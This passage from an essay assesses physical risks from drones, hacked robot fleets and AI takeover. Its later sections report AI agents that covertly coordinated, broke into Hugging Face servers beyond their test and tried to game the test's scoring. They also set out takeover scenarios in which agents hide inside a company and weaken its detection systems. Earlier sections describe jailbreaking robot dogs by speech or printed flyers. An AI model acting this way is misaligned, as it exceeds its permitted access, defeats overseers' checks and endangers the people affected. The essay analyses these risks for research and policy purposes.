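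Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty on such weapons, has estimated the cost. As Maas and colleagues explain, Aguirre assumes that each drone costs $100, that half of them succeed, and that delivery doubles the price:

100,000 casualties ÷ 0.5 = 200,000 drones

200,000 × $100 × 2 = $40 million

That is $400 per casualty. Maas and colleagues compare it with estimates of $18 million to $53 million for one North Korean nuclear warhead, and conclude that swarms might be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, but not dramatically so. (The price of one warhead also leaves out most of the cost of a nuclear programme.)

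The war in Ukraine suggests that Aguirre's price is too low. The estimate of 12 to 49 drones per casualty, at $500 each, is 15 to 60 times as high. 100,000 casualties would then take 1.2 million to 4.9 million drones and cost roughly $600 million to $2.4 billion. However, soldiers hide in trenches and use jammers and nets, whereas people on a city street have little protection. Attacking civilians might therefore cost something between Aguirre's price and the Ukraine estimate, and many governments could afford even the higher figure.

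### Objections to the swarm argument

Maas and colleagues doubt that swarms will soon cause a global catastrophe, which they define as at least a million deaths across several regions within a few years at most. One of their main objections is limited supply. They cite a 2019 forecast that the world would buy only about 2,000 attack drones over the next decade.

This objection is out of date. That forecast was for conventional military drones, and Ukraine alone later bought hundreds of times as many small drones in a single year. Causing a million casualties would take 2 million drones at Aguirre's success rate, which is well within what a country at war can make, but 12 million to 49 million at the rates estimated for Ukraine, which is much harder.

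Delivery is now a more serious obstacle. Most cheap drones have to take off within about 20 kilometres of their victims. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks and attacked several air bases, and President Zelensky said the operation took more than a year and a half to prepare. A 200,000-drone attack would be about 1,700 times as large. Terrorists would struggle to prepare one unnoticed, as Maas and colleagues also argue. An invading army could launch one more easily, because it would already have trucks and launch sites near the city.

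Defences and shelter would also limit the harm. A drone with a small explosive charge cannot easily kill people behind thick walls, so an attack would become less effective once people went indoors. A chemical or biological payload could make each drone far deadlier, but the attacker would need enough of it, and the drone would only be a way to spread it.

Governments that want to kill 100,000 people also have other weapons, so there is good reason to doubt that swarms would add much to what nuclear powers can do. This argument is weaker for countries without nuclear weapons, and for governments that want to kill one part of their own population. Maas and colleagues mention genocide and mass repression as cases that need more research. A government cannot use a nuclear bomb to kill selected people in a city it wants to keep, but drones that recognise faces or uniforms could kill them without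 soldiers willing to take part.

A well-resourced state could plausibly use drones to kill as many people as a small nuclear bomb would. Killing a million people would require a much larger campaign or weak defences. A terrorist group seems unlikely to manage an attack of either size for now.

### Negotiations in late 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty with 128 member states. The members act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

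An expert group adopted a report on 4 September 2026 that set out possible elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", according to a United Nations transcript. This left open whether the rules would be binding. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement at a conference in Geneva in November. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one.

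The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Instead, the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and members will decide afterwards whether it should be binding (JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026)). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing laws of war cover these weapons.

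Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about 2 a.m. on the final night, the draft called on states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold works for an organisation that advocates a treaty, but JURIST and ABC News describe the same outcome. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

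Supporters could try to agree on a treaty in another forum that doesn't require consensus. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* suggests that they would have a large majority in the UN General Assembly. However, supporting a resolution doesn't commit a state to signing a treaty, and the countries with the most advanced weapons might stay out.

A ban on fully autonomous weapons would prevent few of today's drone casualties, because a person still picks the target in most drone attacks. It would matter more if a few people launched a swarm of more drones than they could direct.

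## What could happen if many robots were hacked at once

An army that wants to attack a city with drones has to build them and bring them within range. Someone who hacked robots that people already own would not have to do either, because the machines would already be in homes, warehouses and streets. Cyber risk and robotics risk would then be the same risk, because the attack would combine the reach of software with the physical force of machines. This combination worried Calo.

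There is no public record of anyone hijacking a large fleet of robots to injure people. The evidence consists of scenarios, tests on small numbers of machines, and flaws that researchers found before criminals used them.

### The RAND paper

The most detailed warning comes from the research organisation RAND. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) raise the possibility that "millions of proliferated robots are a software update away" from acting for an enemy that uses AI.

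Vermeer and colleagues base their argument on two trends combined. Robots are spreading into ordinary places, and more of them can move around, grip things and do many different jobs. AI may also reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. An attacker with AGI might find flaws in robots more easily and then direct huge numbers of hijacked machines at once. Vermeer and colleagues compare a hijacked robot to an insider threat, such as a disloyal employee, because it is already past physical barriers such as locked doors.

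Their table shows what different attackers might do:

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Stalking and extortion | Isolated assaults | A mass-casualty event | None listed |
| Organised groups | Threats against opposing groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
| Hostile states | Threats against leaders and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency using robots | General warfare |

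These are judgements about what is conceivable, without probabilities or death tolls. The paper's count of "millions" of robots combines driverless cars, drones and mobile robots from many manufacturers, but one malicious update would normally reach only one manufacturer's machines. The worst scenarios also require mobile, dexterous robots with enough computing power on board to run an AGI, and hardly any robots in use today fit that description. But part of the risk doesn't depend on dexterity or AGI, because a hijacked car can kill people without either.

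Vermeer and colleagues consider only civilian robots that an attacker turns against their owners. They exclude robots that a hostile state builds and sends to war, such as the drones that cause most of the casualties in Ukraine. Their paper is less alarming than its title. They expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and they say that existing security practices could reduce the risks if companies applied them properly.

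### The port scenario

The paper's main example is an attack on the neighbouring ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Hijacked robots, vehicles and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks in the area. Driverless vehicles block the motorways to keep emergency services out, and driverless locomotives block the railways. About a million people live or work close enough to be at direct risk from the explosions, fires and chemicals. The attack also damages a significant part of the country's oil refining and disrupts a third of its container shipping capacity.

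The million is the number of people exposed, not an estimate of deaths. If 1% of them died (an invented figure), the toll would be 10,000. At the official American valuation of a life, those deaths would represent a loss of $142 billion, not counting any damage to trade.

Ukraine needed more than a year and a half to prepare an attack with 117 smuggled drones. An attacker who hijacked machines already near the port could skip the smuggling, but civilian robots don't carry explosives. Somebody would have to obtain a large quantity and load it unnoticed, and AGI would not make that step much easier. The blocked roads are more believable, because the vehicles would only have to stop.

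### The 2015 Jeep demonstration

In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that they could remotely control parts of a Jeep. According to the FBI's *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, the car was an unaltered 2014 model from a dealer, and the work took several months. At 5 to 10 miles per hour, the researchers could shut down the engine, disable the brakes and steer. At any speed, they could operate the door locks, turn signals and radio. An attacker could have done this from anywhere on the phone company's national network.

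The demonstration involved one car. The researchers estimated that 471,000 vehicles were open to the same kind of attack, according to the technology company Thales, but nobody tested whether an attacker could control thousands of them at once. Fiat Chrysler, the manufacturer, recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. Fortune (2015) reported that the carmaker knew of no injuries from anyone exploiting the software.

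The Jeep hack is strong evidence that an attacker could dangerously control a single car at low speed, and fairly good evidence that the same method would have worked on many others. It is not evidence that anyone could have steered half a million cars into traffic.

The phone company blocked the long-distance route into all the cars before the researchers published their work. Fixing the cars themselves took longer, because owners had to visit a dealer or install an update from a USB drive sent by mail. The FBI warned that criminals could mail their own drives containing malicious software.

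### Flaws in Unitree robots

Much of the evidence on walking robots concerns Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoids and robot dogs. In early 2025, researchers found a way to access an older Unitree robot dog over the internet. Unitree replied that the flaw did not affect its newer models, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025).

Researchers disclosed a different flaw in the newer models that September. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reported that it gave an attacker complete control of two kinds of robot dog and two kinds of humanoid. Unitree's models all use software that grew out of the same code, according to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, so one flaw could affect all four. The researchers said that an infected robot could infect others in wireless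 range and give an attacker "an army of robots", but the attack they published only made a robot restart.

Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, reports that in August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme gained full control of a Unitree G1 humanoid without touching it and tested how the attack could pass between two robots in the same room. Laflamme warned that an attacker could switch off collision detection on the roughly 90-pound (41-kilogram) robot. Unitree fixed one essential part of the problem in its cloud service before Laflamme published. It then released an update that reportedly blocks the whole attack, though Laflamme had not checked it, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

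The short range of these attacks limits the harm they could do. WannaCry could reach any vulnerable computer on the internet, whereas a worm that travels only between nearby robots needs many of them close together to keep spreading. It might take over a warehouse full of humanoids, but it would not easily spread across a city where they are in separate buildings.

Hackers may also be unlikely to use a robot for violence. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that the G1 sent sensor data to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator, and that it could be used to attack other computers. A spy or a thief would probably keep the robot behaving normally, since an assault would reveal the hack.

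Unitree's record may not be typical. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) compares six robot dog platforms and finds that security varies greatly between manufacturers. Researchers study Unitree more because its robots are cheap and easy to buy, so some of the difference in known flaws may come from that extra attention.

### Harmful orders to robots run by AI models

If an AI model controls the robot, an attacker may not need to break into its software. *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026) reports that presenters at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 talked a Unitree robot dog into attacking a person. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* describes a test in Taiwan two months earlier, in which a robot dog made a heart gesture when it saw a picture of a smiling woman. When researchers from the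 security company VicOne placed a flyer with combat wording over the picture, the robot raised its fists instead.

There is also some evidence that hacked robots could injure people. *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a test in which a hacked humanoid stabbed a stand-in for a human hand.

These demonstrations agree with a larger body of research. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 500 papers, lists jailbreaks among the attacks that can make a robot carry out prohibited actions. Filtering out violent language is an incomplete defence because an instruction with no harmful words can still cause a dangerous movement (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, *From bits to atoms*, 2026). For example, a robot told to "put the pan down" could injure a child whose hand is on the table.

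Each of the three demonstrations involved a single robot. Robots that run the same model probably share its weaknesses, but an attacker still has to get the words to each one. A flyer works only on robots that can see it. A message sent through a cloud service shared by a whole fleet could reach every robot in it, but none of the demonstrations included such an attack.

### Flaws that reached whole fleets

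The flaws with the widest reach have mostly been in small household machines. In 2026, a researcher found that credentials from one Shark robot vacuum could command other Shark vacuums in the same cloud region. James (2026), in *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, reported in mid-July that the company had not fixed the flaw four months after the researcher told it about the problem. The company fixed it within days of that report. A flaw in DJI's Romo vacuum exposed cameras, microphones and home maps on thousands of devices (Tatar, 2026, *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access*).

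TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes a talking toy with worse flaws. A researcher could read the conversations of what seemed to be every active Eiliko. The researcher also rewrote the memory of a reporter's Eiliko, which then claimed that the reporter's parents were dead. An attacker could have altered the whole fleet at once, the researcher said.

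| Machine | Controlled in tests | Possible reach | Control shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep, 2015 | 1 | 471,000 | Engine, brakes and steering at low speed |
| Unitree G1, 2026 | 2 | Any G1 in wireless range | The whole robot |
| Shark vacuum, 2026 | 1, through another | About 674,000 | The whole vacuum |
| Eiliko toy, 2026 | 1 | 68,000 | Speech |

The 674,000 vacuums sent replies suggesting that they had the vulnerable feature, but the researcher did not try to control them. A hijacked vacuum can spy on its owner but can hardly hurt anyone. The Jeep hack is more worrying because it could have reached hundreds of thousands of vehicles, each heavy enough to kill.

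A new database suggests that many robots remain open to attack. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that a group of robot hackers found confirmed fixes for only 127 of 255 known robot flaws, or about half, compared with 90% of flaws in AI software. Manufacturers may have fixed other flaws without announcing it. The group judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety, but this is its own assessment, not a count of attacks.

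### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how a fleet attack could turn into injuries. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose there are a million connected vehicles, an attacker can control half of them, 5% are moving when the attack begins, and 10% of the moving ones injure one person each:

1,000,000 × 50% × 5% × 10% = 2,500 injuries

Crashes on American roads injure around 6,500 people on an average day, and about one person dies for every 60 injured. At that ratio, the attack would kill about 42 people, a loss of roughly $600 million at the official value of a life. That is about a third of Cyence's $1.7 billion estimate for the CrowdStrike outage, or a ninth of Parametrix's $5.4 billion estimate. If all the crashes happened in one city, though, its hospitals could not treat everyone, and more of the injured would die.

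Because the factors are multiplied together, doubling any one of them doubles the total. The most important factors are therefore those whose true values could be furthest from the first guess. The next table changes one assumption at a time, using low and high values that are also invented.

| Assumption | Low value | Injuries | High value | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share the attacker can control | 5% | 250 | 100% | 5,000 |
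| Share moving | 1% | 500 | 15% | 7,500 |
| Share of moving vehicles that injure someone | 0.1% | 25 | 50% | 12,500 |

The last row has by far the widest range because it depends on what the attacker can make a vehicle do. Cutting engine power will injure few people, but making cars accelerate towards pedestrians could injure many. The Jeep researchers controlled steering and brakes only at low speed, which suggests a low value for ordinary cars of that period. A high value is easier to believe for driverless cars, because software steers and brakes them at every speed.

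Driverless cars also change the second row. An attacker can use ordinary cars only while people are driving them, but may be able to start driverless cars on command. If all 500,000 vulnerable vehicles set off, the original calculation gives 50,000 injuries instead of 2,500. The real number would be lower, since people would get off the streets once they heard the news.

With all three low values, the attack injures about one person or nobody. If the attacker controls every vehicle, all of them are moving, and half injure someone, the attack causes 500,000 injuries and, at the same ratio, about 8,300 deaths. This range is too wide for the calculation to be useful as a forecast, but it does show that even an extreme attack on a million cars would probably kill thousands of people rather than millions. A deliberate attack could, however, cause more deaths per injury than ordinary crashes do.

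Today's fleets are much smaller. Under the same extreme assumptions, hacking Waymo's 4,488 cars would cause about 2,200 injuries. Manufacturers shipped at most about 56,000 humanoid robots between the start of 2025 and September 2026. They come from several companies, so a single attack could reach only some of them.

### Cars that only stop

An attacker could do a lot of damage without crashing any cars. In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) modelled what would happen if many cars suddenly stopped at once.

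A road closes when stopped cars line up across all its lanes with no gap wide enough to drive through. On a two-lane road one kilometre long, a stopped car in one lane and a stopped car in the other have about a 2.8% chance of being close enough to do this. Six stopped cars in each lane make 36 such pairs:

1 − (1 − 0.028)^36 = about 64%

A dozen cars have a better than even chance of blocking the road. On a three-lane road, the chance at the same density is only about 15%, because three cars have to line up across the road.

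Vivek and colleagues then applied this to a map of Manhattan. At about 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, or about 10% of the cars that would fit on the island's roads, the street network breaks into separate pieces, and many places lose access to hospitals and fire stations. The four largest manufacturers each made about 10% of the cars registered in New York State. If every car from one of them stopped at rush hour, the chance of breaking up the network would be over 40%, and if every car from two of them stopped, it would be over 95%.

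In the model, the cars stop at random places and nobody moves them. In practice, tow trucks would reopen some streets within hours, though they would have to get through the same traffic. The model also does not estimate deaths, which would depend on how many people needed an ambulance that day. Gridlock would do the most harm if it coincided with another attack, as in the port scenario.

### Four safeguards

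Four common safeguards each lower a different part of the calculation. The table shows the effect of each one alone on the original 2,500 injuries, again using invented values.

| Safeguard | Changed assumption | Injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed suppliers | One attack reaches 10% of vehicles | 500 | Suppliers may share software |
| Staged updates | A malicious update reaches 1% of vehicles | 50 | The attacker can delay the harm |
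| Physical stops | 5% of moving vehicles injure someone | 1,250 | Somebody has to react in time |
| Force and speed limits | 1% of moving vehicles injure someone | 250 | Useful machines need some force |

Using several suppliers makes the worst attack smaller. If five companies with separate software made the vulnerable half of the fleet, a break-in at one would reach only 100,000 vehicles. The average harm might not fall, because attackers would have five companies to target. But a city copes better with five small disasters than with one large one, and gridlock happens only when enough cars stop. Vivek and colleagues calculate that if a city's connected cars used 20 separate networks, hacking any one of them would have less than a 10% chance of splitting the street network into disconnected parts. The systems must be truly separate for this to work, because two brands that use the same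 operating system or cloud service could still fail together.

Feng and colleagues describe update systems as one of the links between a fleet and its shared cloud services, so an attacker who controlled one could reach every robot connected to it. Staged updates, which go to a few machines first, give the company a chance to notice a malicious update before it reaches the rest. But a patient attacker could write an update that works normally for a month and then activates everywhere, and staging doesn't stop an attacker who sends commands directly to the robots. Staging also delays urgent security fixes, which automatic updates can otherwise deliver quickly. DJI patched its vacuums automatically, which is much faster than mailing USB drives to owners, as was done for Jeeps.

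A physical stop cuts the power or applies the brakes through a circuit that the main software cannot override. The World Economic Forum's *AI is interacting with the real world* recommends limits built into hardware and mechanical overrides that work independently of the AI. A hacker who takes over a robot may also control a stop that runs on software. In the Vision 60, a military-style robot dog, researchers found flaws that would let an intruder send the emergency stop command or prevent the real operator from taking back control. Stopping safely is harder for a car than for a factory arm. If the safeguard stopped every hacked car where it was, it would cause the gridlock that Vivek and colleagues modelled, so a car needs to be able to pull over first.

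Force limits reduce harm even when every other defence fails. A robot with weak motors cannot crush someone, whoever controls it. The limit has to be in the motors or gears, since an attacker with full control could remove a software limit. But a weak robot holding a knife is still dangerous, and a car too slow to kill anyone would be of little use on a motorway.

These safeguards also multiply. With five suppliers and a 1% chance of injury, the total falls from 2,500 to 50.

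### RAND's other proposals and their costs

Vermeer and colleagues suggest further rules for governments to consider, including:

- keeping AGI out of the software that moves robots, and using narrower AI instead;
- letting robots receive wireless signals only from authorised controllers;
- allowing software updates only while a robot is at rest and plugged into an authorised charger;
- putting transmitters around places such as refineries to tell robots to keep away;
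- requiring safe shutdown modes that put people first and infrastructure second;
- making robots broadcast their location and status to people and machines nearby;
- banning weapons on civilian robots, and keeping robots out of the most sensitive sites.

Some of these measures could create new weaknesses. A signal that makes every robot keep away or shut down would be valuable to an attacker who could fake it, and a robot that broadcasts its location is easier to find. Updates through a charger suit a warehouse robot that plugs in every night, but they would be awkward for a machine that rarely returns to base.

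Their general principle is more convincing. A robot should have only the hardware and software its job requires, so that a hacker can do less with it. This favours specialised machines over humanoids, whose main attraction is that they can do almost anything. Vermeer and colleagues accept that there are few, if any, ways to restrict dangerous combinations of abilities everywhere without an economic cost. They also expect bans to be hard to enforce, since inspectors would have to check huge numbers of machines and some manufacturers would look for loopholes.

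Owners can prepare without waiting for new rules. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* advises companies to plan for taking a whole fleet offline, and calls a major incident in the next decade "almost certain". Recorded Future sells security services, and it counts espionage and factory shutdowns as major incidents, as well as injuries. In its hypothetical example, a munitions factory removes all 100 of its humanoids after a hack and stops production for weeks while it brings back human workers. Nobody is hurt, but the factory loses output, much as Jaguar Land Rover did.

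## Whether AI would need robots to overpower humanity

An AI that people had lost control of could hijack machines, as a human hacker could. But it would have a weakness that human attackers don't, because it would need people to make its chips and keep its power on.

How much it would need robots depends on its aim. Three aims are easy to confuse:

- Causing mass harm, such as killing millions of people.
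- Taking control, so that people can no longer overrule the AI or switch it off.
- Surviving without people, which means running power stations, chip factories and data centres with no human labour.

The essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* concludes that an AI without robots could kill everyone, and itself with them, or could rule over living people. But an AI that wanted to run a world with no people in it would need robots to keep everything working. Most of this seems right, though killing everyone without robots is probably harder than the essay suggests.

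Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that today's AI systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

### Mass harm and extinction

An AI needs some physical means of killing people, but a robot is only one of them. A cyberattack that blacked out 100 million people for a week could plausibly kill thousands. An AI could also help people make weapons, including biological ones.

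Killing everyone is far harder than causing a catastrophe. Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's paper on hijacked robots, also worked on a RAND study of whether AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer writes that even launching all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. The team concluded that extinction would be immensely difficult to cause, but not impossible.

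It also found that an AI would need four things to succeed: a goal of causing extinction, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to get people's help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people. The fourth is necessary because some people would survive the first disaster, and the AI would have to keep acting while society collapsed. If the power stations failed in the first month, the AI would stop before it had finished. So even an AI indifferent to its own survival might need machines to maintain its power supply.

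These conditions do not all have to be met at the same time. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that once people had lost control, an AI could rule for decades while it built the robots it lacked. If that is right, the most important question is whether an AI could take control without robots.

### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AI could overpower humanity. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he sets aside why AIs might turn against people and considers only whether they would win. He assumes that each AI can do whatever a skilled person could do remotely from a computer, but not that it is much cleverer than humans. The AIs' main advantage in his scenario is their numbers.

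The numbers come from the gap between the cost of training an AI and the cost of running it. Karnofsky uses estimates from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which training the first human-level AI takes about 10^30 calculations and running one copy takes about 10^14 per second. If the developer then used the same amount of computing power to run copies:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 per second = 10^16 seconds of running time

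10^16 ÷ 31.5 million seconds in a year = about 317 million copies for a year

That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The result depends heavily on how much computing power each copy needs. If each needed 100 times as much, there would be about 3 million copies. But Karnofsky expects the population to grow quickly whatever its initial size, because the AIs could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on it.

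People could respond by unplugging the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, but suggests that they could recruit human allies by deceiving or blackmailing people, or by promising them good treatment later. These allies could rent buildings and servers in their own names, so the property would look like any other business. The AIs could also use a company's own servers while appearing to do the work it had given them. From such a "headquarters" they could make money, design weapons, set up factories and break into other people's machines.

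Karnofsky compares AI without robots to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Few of us would feel safe just because they were far away.

The comparison is persuasive about how an AI could begin. But the later steps in Karnofsky's account involve factories, robots and military equipment, so it supports the claim that AIs could acquire such machines more than the claim that they could overpower humanity without them. A large digital workforce also speeds up some jobs much more than others. Three hundred million AI engineers might design a factory in a day, but people or robots would still have to build it.

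The argument also assumes that AIs all over the world cooperate against people, including the AIs that people use for defence. Karnofsky thinks that having many rival companies and governments with AI would not help if this happened. That follows, but the argument depends heavily on the assumption. If half the AIs stayed loyal, the defenders would have a digital workforce as large as the attackers', as well as control of most of the world's physical equipment.

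### People as an AI's hands

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give a similar answer in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* on the book's companion website. They argue that an AI could get people to help by paying, blackmailing or tricking them, or simply by asking. Crime bosses have run their organisations from prison in much the same way. An AI could also take over robots by hacking them or persuading their owners, and companies might put AIs in charge of robot fleets without any persuasion. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI might not need robots if it had a few human assistants in a suitable laboratory.

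Their examples show that AI can already influence people. Many users demanded the return of GPT-4o, a flattering model, after OpenAI switched it off. A language model once caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. But going to a parade takes little effort or risk, and nobody who went thought it would hurt anyone. Getting people to help overthrow their own government would be much harder.

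Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety research, argues in a 2026 research note that AI's dependence on people protects humanity, and that capable robots would remove this protection. Today, AI mostly can't cause physical harm without people's help, and the most dangerous actions need several people to agree. An army of capable robots could act without human cooperation and maintain itself. Coefficient Giving adds that robots could be catastrophic well before they amounted to an army, for example if they could attack world leaders.

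This seems a better description of the present than the claim that bodies hardly matter. But people can refuse to help only if they understand what they are helping with. A landlord who rents a warehouse to an AI's front company, or an electrician who wires it, has no reason to object. An AI's need for human cooperation is therefore a strong safeguard against obviously violent steps, but a much weaker one against preparations that look ordinary.

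### The Hugging Face break-in

The best evidence of what AI agents can do through networks alone comes from July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers, and later to an OpenAI research cluster.

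The agents cooperated without anyone telling them to, which makes Karnofsky's assumption easier to believe. But they all came from one company, so the break-in is little evidence that the AIs of rival companies or governments would cooperate.

The incident is also not evidence about physical power. The agents used no robots and are not known to have tried to recruit anyone. They were taking a hacking test, under weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public models have, and mostly tried to find out how the test was scored so they could cheat. Cotra, who helped investigate the incident, said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that the agents barely thought about humans. Each had a set task and a limited budget, and they apparently could not launch more copies of themselves during the period she studied. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered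 with its public models or software (The Record).

### Control without independence

Cotra nevertheless thinks the incident was more than halfway from the simple cheating of six months earlier to an AI takeover. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes how the rest might happen. Agents could secretly keep running inside an AI company, weaken the systems meant to detect them, and bring newer, more capable models into their group. The company would hand over more of its work to AI until the hidden group controlled how future models were made. By then governments and armies may depend on those models, and the group could seize power through them. Cotra expects agents to be capable of the first step, a hidden presence in the company, by about February 2027, though this is not a forecast of a takeover by then.

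Nearly all of this takeover scenario is digital, and the physical part at the end is the vaguest. One reader asked what the mechanism would be and suggested possibilities including nuclear threats and a sudden robot coup. An AI that ran a country's military software would still need soldiers to obey its orders or weapons that could act without soldiers. In most drone attacks, a person still picks the target. A takeover would therefore be much easier in a world with automated armies, even if the AI had no robots of its own.

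In a January 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that an AI could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while depending on people for important physical work. Coefficient Giving cites her for a stronger claim, that self-sufficiency is a prerequisite for any lasting takeover.

Cotra's version is more convincing, because an AI could depend on people's work without needing their consent. Engineers keep the grid running for their own families as well as for data centres. If they all went on strike to shut down an AI, hospitals would lose power too. Human dictators also depend on workers who could bring them down, and some have ruled for decades.

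An AI in this position would still have a serious weakness, because it could not kill most people without harming itself and would have to keep preventing them from organising against it.

### What self-sufficiency would take

Cotra's test for self-sufficient AI is whether AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To pass, they would have to physically maintain existing infrastructure, including power lines, cooling systems and the buildings that house their chips. They would also have to expand it by mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, making chips from the wafers, and building data centres and power stations. At first they could grow by making their software more efficient, but Cotra expects those gains to run out.

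She argues that AIs would need to reach this point before killing the last humans, or they would destroy themselves too. This applies to any AI that cares about surviving or has a goal it must survive to pursue. It would not restrain an AI that misjudged how much it depended on people.

The robots would also have to exist already. An AI might know how to run a power station with robots, but if nobody had built them, it could lose electricity before it built them itself. Cotra expects companies to remove this obstacle by racing to automate chip production as soon as they can.

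No industry today is close to running without people. Another 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence points out that removing all the humans from any major sector would still reduce its output to zero. Tractors and combine harvesters have greatly increased how much food each farmer can grow, but no food would be harvested if all the farmers stopped working. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can produce something on their own, however slowly. Self-sufficiency requires adequacy in every step of making and powering AI.

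### The Cotra and Lee forecasts

Forecasts of when AI might become self-sufficient differ by decades. In a 2026 issue of *Asterisk* magazine, Cotra debated the timing with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered driverless cars and other robots for years (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*). Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee thinks the chance is less than 10% within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

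Lee relies partly on experience. Six years earlier, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind them is now much bigger, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Waymo's cars also work, but Lee expects it to be years before most taxis are driverless. These examples are good evidence that useful robots spread slowly when they have to make a profit and satisfy regulators. It is less clear whether the same applies to chip factories, where demand already exceeds supply and robots would not share a pavement with the public.

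#### Dexterity

A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Lee thinks today's humanoid robots are far from being able to do this. Dancing is easier for them, because it depends mostly on physics the robot can calculate in advance.

Cotra suspects that software limits robots more than their hands do, and she thinks software was also the bigger problem for driverless cars. Coefficient Giving's note gives her some support, citing a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the largest models for handling objects use only about 1% as much computing power in training as the leading models in other fields. These models are held back by a lack of data, which robots already at work could supply. If they do, dexterity could improve quickly once enough robots are in use. But more data would not help much if the hands had too few sensors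 to collect the right kind.

Lee himself weakens this objection. He says cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned other machines to suit them, for instance with bigger knobs.

#### Repair

Lee's point about repair is stronger. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need fixing after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts.

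Whether robots could sustain themselves depends on how much of their time goes on repairs. If a robot works for 150 hours between breakdowns and each repair takes 30 hours of robot labour, including making the parts, repairs use a fifth of the robots' working time and leave plenty for other jobs. If each repair took 150 hours, the robots would have no time for anything else.

An AI could therefore use robots that no company would buy, as long as they repaired themselves faster than they broke. But companies have to buy robots first, or there will be no large fleet for the AI to use. Lee's objection is mostly about how long that will take.

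#### The last one per cent

Lee expects most automation to come from specialised machines that do 95 to 99% of a job, with people nearby to carry parts or clear faults. Those people may be needed at a particular mine in Chile or up a telephone pole, so a small group in one place could not do all the remaining work.

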